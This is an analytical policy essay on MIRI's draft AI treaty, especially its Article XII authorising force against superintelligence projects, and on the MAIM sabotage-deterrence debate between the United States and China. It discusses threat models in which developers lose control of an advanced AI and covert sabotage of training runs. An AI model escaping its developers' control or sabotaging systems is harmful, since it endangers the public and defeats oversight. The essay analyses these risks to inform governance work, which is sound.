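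Klyman and Piliero's first objection is sound, but a compute limit partly avoids it. They point out that the same AI system could help to design medicines or nerve agents, so inspectors cannot sort peaceful models from harmful ones. Under a limit on FLOP, inspectors would not have to, because the limit applies to every large run whatever its purpose. That makes it easier to check, but like Coe and Vaynman's imaginary ban on all motor vehicles, it also rules out harmless uses. The draft allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, and inspectors would have to judge a run's purpose to apply them.

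On the second point, Horowitz and Kahn exaggerate how well suppliers control bomb material. North Korea made its own plutonium and Iran enriched its own uranium, in plants much simpler than a factory for advanced chips. But they are right that chip-making may not stay concentrated. They cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Ansari guesses that chip-making will become less concentrated sometime between 2032 and 2036, about when the most useful hardware checks might be ready.

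Much of the disagreement about inspection is about what inspectors would be trying to prevent. If AI's value rises gradually, as the third objection holds, a small violation gains a state very little, and inspectors can miss some without much harm, as they could under a treaty that allowed a hundred nuclear weapons instead of none. MIRI's draft needs such strict checks because MIRI assumes that a single superintelligence could kill everyone. Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept", although they concede that it could give its creator a lasting advantage.

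Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on more modest grounds. Many of the works in her review use nuclear history as a source of ideas and warnings, and learning that a policy would fail for AI is itself useful. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one study she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other countries could easily raise a similar objection to a treaty whose governing council initially has two members.

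Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set common standards for technologies that many countries use. Such bodies work well when governments want their aircraft to land safely at each other's airports, but they are much less useful against a government that wants to train a forbidden model in secret.

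## A draft treaty clause that would authorise force

Article XII of the MIRI draft, "Protective Actions", would explicitly permit each member to use sabotage or military force to stop the development of superintelligence, including against a government that trains a forbidden model. No nonproliferation treaty in force gives its members this permission. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for other articles, members can recommend sanctions and take grave cases to the UN.

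### Who may attack, and when

The table sets out the main rules of Article XII.

| Question | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Who may act? | Any member state, on its own decision |
| Against whom? | Any state or other actor, including non-members and states that have left |
| On what evidence? | "Credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence in breach of the draft, or of an imminent intention to start |
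| After which milder measures? | Normally trade, financial and visa restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council, but an attacker may skip them in an emergency |
| By what means? | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, or military attack on AI hardware |
| With what explanation? | A public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping, at the start or "as soon as security permits" |
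| Until when? | Until the coalition certifies that the work has ended, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
| Who reviews it? | The Executive Council, afterwards |

The force must be necessary and proportionate, and no member may use it as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. Other members promise not to retaliate or impose sanctions over an action that follows these rules.

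The draft's definitions treat any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to show that anyone intended to build one. This would spare members the kind of argument that governments had for years over Iraq and Iran, when they tried to infer a weapons purpose from ambiguous facts. But a drug company that trained a chemistry model slightly above the limit without permission would also legally count as trying to build a superintelligence. The rule on proportionate force ought to protect the company from bombing, though the attacker would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

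### Five days to explain, one day to open the door

Scher and colleagues hope their dispute procedure is quick enough that members will wait for an answer before attacking. A member with a concern notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the equivalent rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council can step in. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

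A member with credible information can also immediately request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, and both the accuser and the accused must have approved the inspectors.

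The process would take six days, five for an explanation and one for access, plus however long the Council takes. That should be quick enough to catch a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s early in a four-month training run, but far too slow to stop the run from passing the legal limit.

Inspecting before attacking matters because most suspicious sites will probably be compliant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligence agencies investigate 200 sites, two of which host forbidden runs. The agencies find the evidence credible for 90% of the sites with forbidden runs and 2% of the compliant ones. On average they would flag 1.8 sites with forbidden runs and about 4 compliant ones. If every flagged site were attacked, nearly 70% of attacks would hit a site that had broken no rule. If inspectors visited every flagged site first and cleared nine in ten of the compliant ones, that share would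 fall to about 18%. Yet Article XII does not list inspection among its milder measures, so a member could impose sanctions, appeal to the Security Council and then bomb a site that no inspector had visited.

The voting rule causes more trouble. Because the Council acts only by consensus, the United States or China can block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. (Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.)

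An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, had a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A simple majority could approve an inspection. This council would have been fairer to smaller states and harder for one power to obstruct. But Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both the United States and China, and that a small council can adapt the rules faster. They expect the two powers to monitor each other with their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

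### What the cited precedents show

Scher and colleagues cite four precedents for Article XII: sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the strikes of June 2025, and the UN inspections in Iraq with the bombing that followed. They add that precedent shows that a plan can be carried out, "not that it will be effective". Whether the precedents were lawful is a separate question.

The UN sanctions on Iran were lawful because the Security Council ordered them. The heavier American and European oil sanctions probably helped produce the 2015 deal. The case is therefore good evidence for the milder measures in Article XII, but it provides little evidence about the use of force.

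Stuxnet is the kind of covert sabotage the clause would permit. Output at Natanz still rose despite the attack. Michael Schmitt, lead author of a manual on international law and cyber warfare, told The Washington Times (2013) that the manual's experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. No government has offered a legal justification for it, and an unacknowledged attack could never satisfy Article XII's rule on public statements.

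The June 2025 strikes on Iran show that governments will bomb enrichment plants that inspectors are still visiting. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, judged the strikes unlawful in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) called them "manifest violations" of the UN Charter's core rules. But Just Security lists the United States, France and Germany among the governments that reaffirmed Israel's right to self-defence. The strikes wrecked the plants but also ended inspections there, so no inspectorate could have certified that the threat was over.

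UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq were lawful and effective, but they followed a war that Iraq had lost. Operation Desert Fox in 1998 is a much weaker precedent. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq without a new Security Council vote and over Russian and Chinese objections, and the bombing ended UNSCOM's inspections.

The Security Council authorised the clearly lawful measures among these precedents. Governments carried out the attacks on their own judgement, and Article XII would turn that practice into a right.

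MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action. Chapter VII lets the Security Council authorise force against any state, whether or not that state has signed a particular treaty. But the Council decides collectively, whereas Article XII leaves the decision to each member. Chapter VII might also make Article XII unnecessary in some cases. If the United States and China led a coalition against superintelligence, they could ask the Council to authorise force against a third country. They would need nine votes, including their own, and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

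### Could a treaty make such an attack lawful?

Article XII appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it interprets as possibly requiring "pre-emptive actions". Most of these actions would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a training run is not an imminent attack. The disaster that MIRI fears most may be an accident, in which a government or company loses control of an AI it hoped to use, rather than an attack by a state. Using self-defence to justify force against a state with no hostile intention would greatly extend the law.

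Gill concludes that states have not acquired a separate right of "forcible counterproliferation" from cases like Osirak. The ban on force is widely accepted as a peremptory norm, a basic rule that states cannot contract out of. Nearly all states would therefore have to accept a new exception. Lawyers also recognise a plea of necessity for emergencies, but it cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm.

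States have sometimes tolerated force without a clear legal basis. Gill's examples include the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999. Gill thinks states can tolerate such force only if a negotiated settlement was virtually out of reach and the force went no further than the emergency required. Article XII sets quite similar conditions, requiring that force be proportionate and a last resort. An attack that met Article XII's conditions might therefore be illegal but escape serious condemnation.

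Consent gives the drafters a better argument for using force against members. *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2023) argues that force on a state's own territory is lawful within the limits of what that state has agreed to. It holds that consent takes the action outside the ban on force altogether, so a treaty granting consent need not conflict with a peremptory norm. In 2017, after The Gambia's president lost an election and refused to leave office, Senegal sent in troops on behalf of a West African regional organisation. Senegal justified this by citing an appeal from the election's winner.

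The closest treaty model is the African Union's founding act. *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU's Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris about unilateral humanitarian intervention (UHI), explains that members, by ratifying the act, empowered the union's assembly to authorise force on their territory to stop international crimes. An assembly of all the members' leaders has to approve any such intervention, whereas Article XII would let a single neighbour act on its own evidence.

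Older treaties did give that kind of power to individual states. Mageste Castelar Campos (2020) describes "treaties of guarantee", under which stronger states could intervene alone to preserve a form of government or ruling dynasty in weaker ones. They fell into disuse after the UN Charter, but Cyprus accepted one in 1960. If joint action was impossible, it let Greece, Turkey or Britain act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. In 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. The coup government fell within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive the next month, and its troops are still in the north. Article XII's ban on permanent occupation is clearer than anything in the Cyprus treaty, but an attacker with a strong army could ignore it just as easily.

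A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that never signed it, so consent cannot justify force against them. States that withdraw are a harder case, because the draft keeps them liable to attack after they leave, and a lawyer could argue that they agreed to this when they joined. As precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but those sanctions did not depend on anything North Korea had accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

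The legal case for Article XII is therefore weakest against non-members, whom MIRI expects to be a main target of enforcement. The drafters admitted in the earlier version that they were "not well-versed in international law" and expected experts to revise the text. Experts could improve the wording, but a state that refuses to sign would still not have consented to it.

### Is it better to say it openly?

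Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements leave the threat of force unstated. They made it explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty and think a clear rule deters better than a vague one. Writing the rule down also lets them limit the use of force. They add that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

A public statement of the conditions for stopping would have helped with both Stuxnet and the sanctions on Iraq. Iran could not tell from Stuxnet what would make the sabotage stop, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that disarming would end the sanctions. But the draft would let an attacker delay the statement until security permits, and a government running a long sabotage campaign could easily claim that security never permits it.

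A bigger weakness is that the attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible. The Bush administration regarded its evidence on Iraq as credible in 2003, and could have published a valid Protective Action Statement about weapons that did not exist. Israel could have published one in June 2025, though it would have found the rule on last resort harder to satisfy because the United States was still holding talks with Iran.

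Under the draft, the Executive Council would judge such questions afterwards and could punish misuse like any other violation. This might restrain most members, but it would not restrain the United States or China, because a finding against either would need that country's own vote. The earlier version at least had the council report each action to a conference of all members, where a powerful attacker would have had to face criticism, but the later draft omits that conference.

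The same rule stops the Council from acting against an American or Chinese training run. Either power could still act alone under Article XII, but it would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons and could rely very little on the target's earlier promise not to retaliate.

For a smaller state, the main question is whether Article XII lowers its chance of being attacked despite complying. It would if powerful states felt bound by its conditions, but it would raise that chance if a ready-made legal justification, and a promise from everyone else not to retaliate, made attacks easier to launch. Fear of military consequences and condemnation has stopped some attacks on nuclear plants, so weakening that deterrent is a real danger. The clause seems more likely to raise the risk, at least for states on bad terms with Washington or Beijing, because the two most likely attackers are immune from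 an adverse ruling.

The drafters could probably make the clause safer without giving up the threat of force. They could require a challenge inspection before any attack, unless the suspected state refused one, and bar the attacker and the target from voting on whether the rules had been followed. A great power might well refuse to join on those terms.

### Treaties that lean on other measures

MIRI's plan puts pressure on non-members mainly by restricting their supply of chips. In a post on countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI proposes cutting off their access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, while outsiders' AI services would face import bans. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how to deal with such states. These are odd choices,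 because North Korea now has the bomb and the IAEA cannot say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is.

Chip controls are still a promising alternative to force, because a state without chips cannot carry out a large training run, whatever it intends. But they work slowly and do little against countries that already have millions of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds a plan on the same thresholds, with chip tracking, limits on research, and national laws that other states can verify. Its list of key elements contains no counterpart to Article XII. *The Closing Window* also warns that containing a dangerous model once it exists may be prohibitively difficult, which gives reason to doubt how much a late air strike could achieve.

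Hardware controls could replace some air strikes. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, and chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Another option they describe is to put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Ansari describes an off-switch made of thousands of separate security blocks spread across a chip, each controlling an essential part of it. Withholding a licence kills nobody and is easy to reverse. But a government could also withhold one over an unrelated quarrel, much as sanctions on Iran came to serve many purposes besides nuclear restraint. Technical assessments can also leave political questions unanswered. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, deliberately exclude legal and sovereignty problems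 from their assessment of enforcement methods.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes, more pessimistically, that members cannot switch off each other's chips and that the main consequence of cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke therefore tries to design a treaty that states will want to stay in. It would run for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A fixed end date is easy to verify and makes the treaty less frightening to sign, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could use the time to prepare to race.

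The two designs differ most in how a member can leave. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. That notice period is shorter than in most treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must let other members remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and it remains open to attack after it leaves.

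A government that has decided it needs advanced AI to survive is unlikely to hand over its chips when it leaves the treaty. It would have more reason to leave without notice, or to stay in and cheat. Finke's easier exit reduces that temptation and gives the other members warning, but it means accepting that the treaty may end with everyone racing again. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead of a rival that is catching up. MIRI thinks such a race would probably kill everyone, so it would see an orderly return to racing as little better than a disorderly one.

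## Threats of sabotage and strikes between AI powers

None of the countries whose nuclear plants Israel and the United States bombed could fire a nuclear weapon in return. The United States did not bomb the reactor in North Korea, which could at least shell Seoul. The two leading AI states, the United States and China, each have nuclear missiles that can reach the other's cities. A threat by either to stop the other's training runs by force would be much harder to believe than Israel's threats against its neighbours.

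### What nuclear weapons do to a threat

A threat is credible if the target believes that the attacker would rather carry it out than back down. Suppose a government expects to lose L if its rival's AI project succeeds, and an attack would lower the chance of success by d. The attack would also start a major war with probability e, at a cost of W. Leaving smaller costs aside, attacking is the better choice when

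d × L > e × W

For Israel in 2007, e and W were both fairly small because Syria's army was weak. Between nuclear powers, W includes the loss of whole cities. Suppose, with invented figures, that W is 1,000, L is 200 and d is 0.5. The attack makes sense only if e, the risk of a major war, is below 10%. If the attack would only delay the project, so that d is 0.1, e must be below 2%.

The target can raise e by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh that risk before sabotaging an American data centre, and might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

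A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still make a threat of this kind. Thomas Schelling pointed out that it can take steps that might lead to war by accident, and hope that the other side backs down first. But the threat works only because the danger is real. If each crisis carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of war over ten crises would be about 18%.

Nuclear weapons do help with assurance. Iraq had already disarmed when the United States invaded, and Saddam Hussein could not punish the attack. China or the United States could retaliate against such an attack, so either could give up a forbidden AI project with less fear of being attacked afterward. Either would lose this protection if the other's AI became able to disable its nuclear forces.

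### The argument for MAIM

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction starts from this last fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference to missile strikes. They thought this already described the situation fairly well, and they wanted governments to make it more orderly.

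The argument holds only if rivals can recognise a dangerous project, can disable it, and would rather do so than lose the race, and if the victim will not respond with a general war.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other would survive to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make nuclear retaliation a reliable threat, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each of them.

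| What makes nuclear deterrence work | The situation with AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable red line | No clear point at which AI development becomes intolerable |
| Attacks are visible | Projects may be hidden, or their danger hard to judge |
| The attacker's identity is clear | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace |
| Weapons survive a first strike | Unclear |
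| Retaliation very probably succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild |
| Weapons rarely escape control | Developers might lose control of an advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of this comparison is irrelevant. A state using MAIM would act before the rival's project succeeds instead of retaliating afterwards, so it would not need weapons that survive a first strike. They are right, but a government that has to act beforehand depends even more on the first two rows of the table, because it must recognise the danger in time.

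### Recognising a dangerous project

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. A developer that reached this point might improve its systems so fast that a lead of a few months became overwhelming.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes too late and is too unclear. Automation of research increases gradually, so a developer can approach the line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside how close a developer is to the line, when even the developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and can extend its abilities considerably after training.

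Researchers also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. Both are forecasts, and a government that thought losing meant subjugation would have to plan for the shorter one.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has brought down the American power grid. The example supports their point but is awkward for MAIM, because if a vague American threat can protect the grid from cyberattack, it can presumably protect American data centres too.

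*Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat must set a red line that nobody can monitor until the inspections begin. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments have little reason to build verification systems until deterrence gives them one. Iran's experience partly supports both sides. Pressure helped produce the inspections of 2015, but the attacks of 2025 ended inspections at the bombed plants. Three months after those attacks, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's programme, a comparison that weakens the case for the part of their plan that depends on transparency.

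MIRI would move the red line to something easier to see, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in data centres. This would solve much of the monitoring problem but delay some of AI's benefits. It would also make the threat less credible. A state that passes an early limit may be years from anything dangerous, so L is smaller and less certain, while the harm from a nuclear war stays the same. Leaders might risk war to stop a superintelligence expected next month, but they would find it much harder to justify war over an extra 50,000 chips.

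### Disabling it or delaying it

Hendrycks and Khoja make a fairly strong case that a state can damage a rival's AI industry. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large buildings that give off a lot of heat, many laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few firms.

It is harder to estimate how long the damage would last. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and can return to an earlier saved version. In modelling of strikes on computing capacity, the strikes delay AI development by a few years. In tabletop exercises described by MIRI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. The exercises are weak evidence because the players followed their own assumptions about how sabotage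 works, but the result resembles what happened at Natanz.

This matters because MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means persuading a state that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment, by contrast, threatens further harm, such as attacks on things unrelated to AI. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), examined the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote its argument that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, namely "loss of the program". A government that fears nothing worse than sabotage might therefore see no reason not to try.

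Some invented numbers show how much punishment might be necessary. Let the prize for winning the race be worth 100 and the cost of the attempt 5. If sabotage still leaves a 40% chance of success, trying is worth

0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35

Denial alone would make trying a losing bet only if the saboteurs pushed the chance of success below 5%. Otherwise they would have to add a punishment of more than 58 whenever the attempt failed (35 ÷ 0.6), which is more than half the value of dominating the world. MIRI likewise concludes that if sabotage can only cause delay, MAIM must rely on threats of wider attacks, which are much more likely to escalate.

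Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods would encourage it to choose safer ones, and protecting its data centres would use up money and effort it could have spent on research. This is a reasonable defence, but slowing a rival down is less than deterring it, which was the original promise.

They also argue that a rival which ignores warnings and fortifies its data centres confirms its hostile intentions. But fortification is poor evidence of intent, because a state that only fears attack would protect its machines in the same way as one seeking dominance. Iran, for example, said it built Fordow because it feared attack.

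### How bad would losing be?

Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that the loser of the race faces ruin, as everything so far has assumed. AI may keep improving at a pace that rivals can match, as it did between 2022 and 2025, when by their estimate China was only about six months behind. A state that falls behind might steal the leader's model. It could probably also protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack, even from a state with much better AI.

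Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a small, steady gap would be tolerable, but they worry that a recursion could make it huge before anyone reacted. They also fear that the winner might lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as much as its enemies. That risk gives other states a reason to intervene even if they trust the government in charge. It also gives that government a reason to stop, so a threat of bombing would hardly be necessary if its leaders shared the fear.

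Protecting AI models from theft, though sensible for many reasons, could make an attack on a data centre somewhat more likely. A government that expects to copy a rival's model within weeks has little reason to start a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either sabotaging or stealing the best models.

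### Escalating by steps

MAIM's supporters hope an escalation ladder would keep sabotage limited. A worried state would begin with small, covert interference. It would move to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes, only if the rival carried on. Each step would show resolve and give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja say governments should discuss the steps in advance and tie them to particular dangers.

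They also say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is enough to deter. This is hard to reconcile with the escalation ladder, because the victim of a secret attack can't learn from it what to stop doing, as with Stuxnet. An attacker that makes its identity clear enough to send a message also gives the victim someone to retaliate against.

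The two sides may also disagree about who started the conflict. Companies train AI models every day, and almost nobody regards this as aggression, whereas a missile attack on a data centre would look like an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift towards this view, as it did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a country that has not yet accepted this view will still treat sabotage as aggression and respond accordingly.

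The RAND critics also warn of premature attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government could bomb a data centre even if it had no policy of deterrence by sabotage. Agreed warnings and inspections would make such a mistake less likely. But a policy that trains officials to expect sabotage, and to prepare their own, could also make them quicker to blame an ordinary breakdown on an enemy.

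### Restraint and resilience

RAND researchers published several alternatives in 2026. Root (2026) uses game theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* to explain why restraint is difficult. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would both grow faster if they cooperated than if they sabotaged each other, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The following invented payoffs have the same structure, with the American payoff first.

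| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States gets a higher payoff from sabotage than from restraint, whether China refrains (4 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0). China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and each gets 1.

Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes all make the incentives worse. Repetition often helps cooperation in games like this because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds, but it helps much less if one victory could end the contest for good.

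In Root's model, shared dangers such as the misuse of AI or a loss of control could make cooperation possible. Suppose any sabotage makes the race more reckless and lowers each side's payoff by 2. Sabotaging a country that refrains now yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. But a country that expects to be sabotaged still does better to sabotage too (−1 instead of −2). Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on what each country expects of the other. Inspections and believable promises could help by changing those expectations.

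Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely mainly on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against military uses of a rival's AI, rather than to try to win the AI race or slow it down. They draw on the Cold War, when each side's nuclear forces became able to survive a surprise attack, so neither side had much to gain by striking first.

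*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country's gain from AI is the benefit minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures well may overtake one with slightly better models. Leaders who believed this would see less reason to panic over a rival's temporary lead.

Resilience lowers both L and d in the inequality above. It lowers L because a rival's success would do less harm, and d because an attack on a well-protected industry would achieve less. Both reductions make war less likely. But a lower d also weakens any treaty that relies on force, since a state with hardened data centres could break a compute limit more safely. Hendrycks and Khoja oppose drastic hardening for this reason.

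The two approaches conflict less if governments are careful about what they protect. Securing nuclear command systems, power grids and hospitals against an AI-assisted attack reduces the fear of losing without making a forbidden training run any harder to stop, whereas fortifying the largest data centres does make it harder. A treaty could encourage the first kind of protection and restrict the second, though a government would want a reason to leave its most expensive buildings exposed.

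### The controversy over "Superpowers and AGI"

Most writing on MAIM is about China threatening an American project. In September 2026 a public argument broke out over the United States threatening a Chinese one. CNAS had published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, on 27 August. A week later the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the story as *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summed up the idea as bombing China's data centres "to smithereens".

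The report formally recommends a milder step, which is for the US government to hold a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its eight other recommendations include opening diplomatic channels with China and preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China develops it first. Wilkins writes that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, but Stokes explicitly declines to judge whether it will arrive and analyses a world in which it does.

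Stokes does, however, discuss the strikes mentioned in the headlines. He considers sabotage, cyberattacks and military attacks on data centres as options, including attacks before China has AGI, and says that planners would have to consider the risk of a general war. At an online event on 3 September, he said that agencies such as the Department of Defense should begin working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

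William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over how China might use them in future. The Chinese portal china.com used an equivalent phrase in its headline, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), roughly "Utterly reckless: US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres".

Planning for a strike is not the same as recommending one, and American officials who plan honestly might well conclude that a strike would be a terrible idea. Stokes himself gives them a reason to wait. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. That weakens the case for risking war to prevent it.

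Stokes's treatment of cyberattacks is more questionable. In a passage that Wilkins quotes, he suggests that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But the United States has reserved the right to answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and American planners could not count on China to show more restraint. The timing was also unfortunate. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to set up a channel for further talks, and they were due to meet again in Washington in the month of publication. Even knowing that a think tank does not speak for the government, Chinese officials would have reason to ask whether data from an inspection agreement might help American planners choose targets.

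### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

By then Iran had already attacked commercial data centres, striking Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its war with the United States and Israel. Such centres run software for many customers at once, so damage to one can interrupt services for people uninvolved in the war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

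The strikes show that a government at war will target data centers. They are much weaker evidence that a government would attack one to enforce a limit on AI. Iran was not trying to stop a training run, and no rule on computing power was in force. Amazon and the two Gulf states also could not have ended the danger by admitting inspectors or switching off some chips.

Iran was also already under attack when it struck, so it had far less to lose from escalation than a government at peace. The countries it hit had no nuclear weapons. An American or Chinese leader considering a strike on the other's data centres would be deciding whether to start a war with a nuclear power, and we can't infer from events in the Gulf how either would choose.
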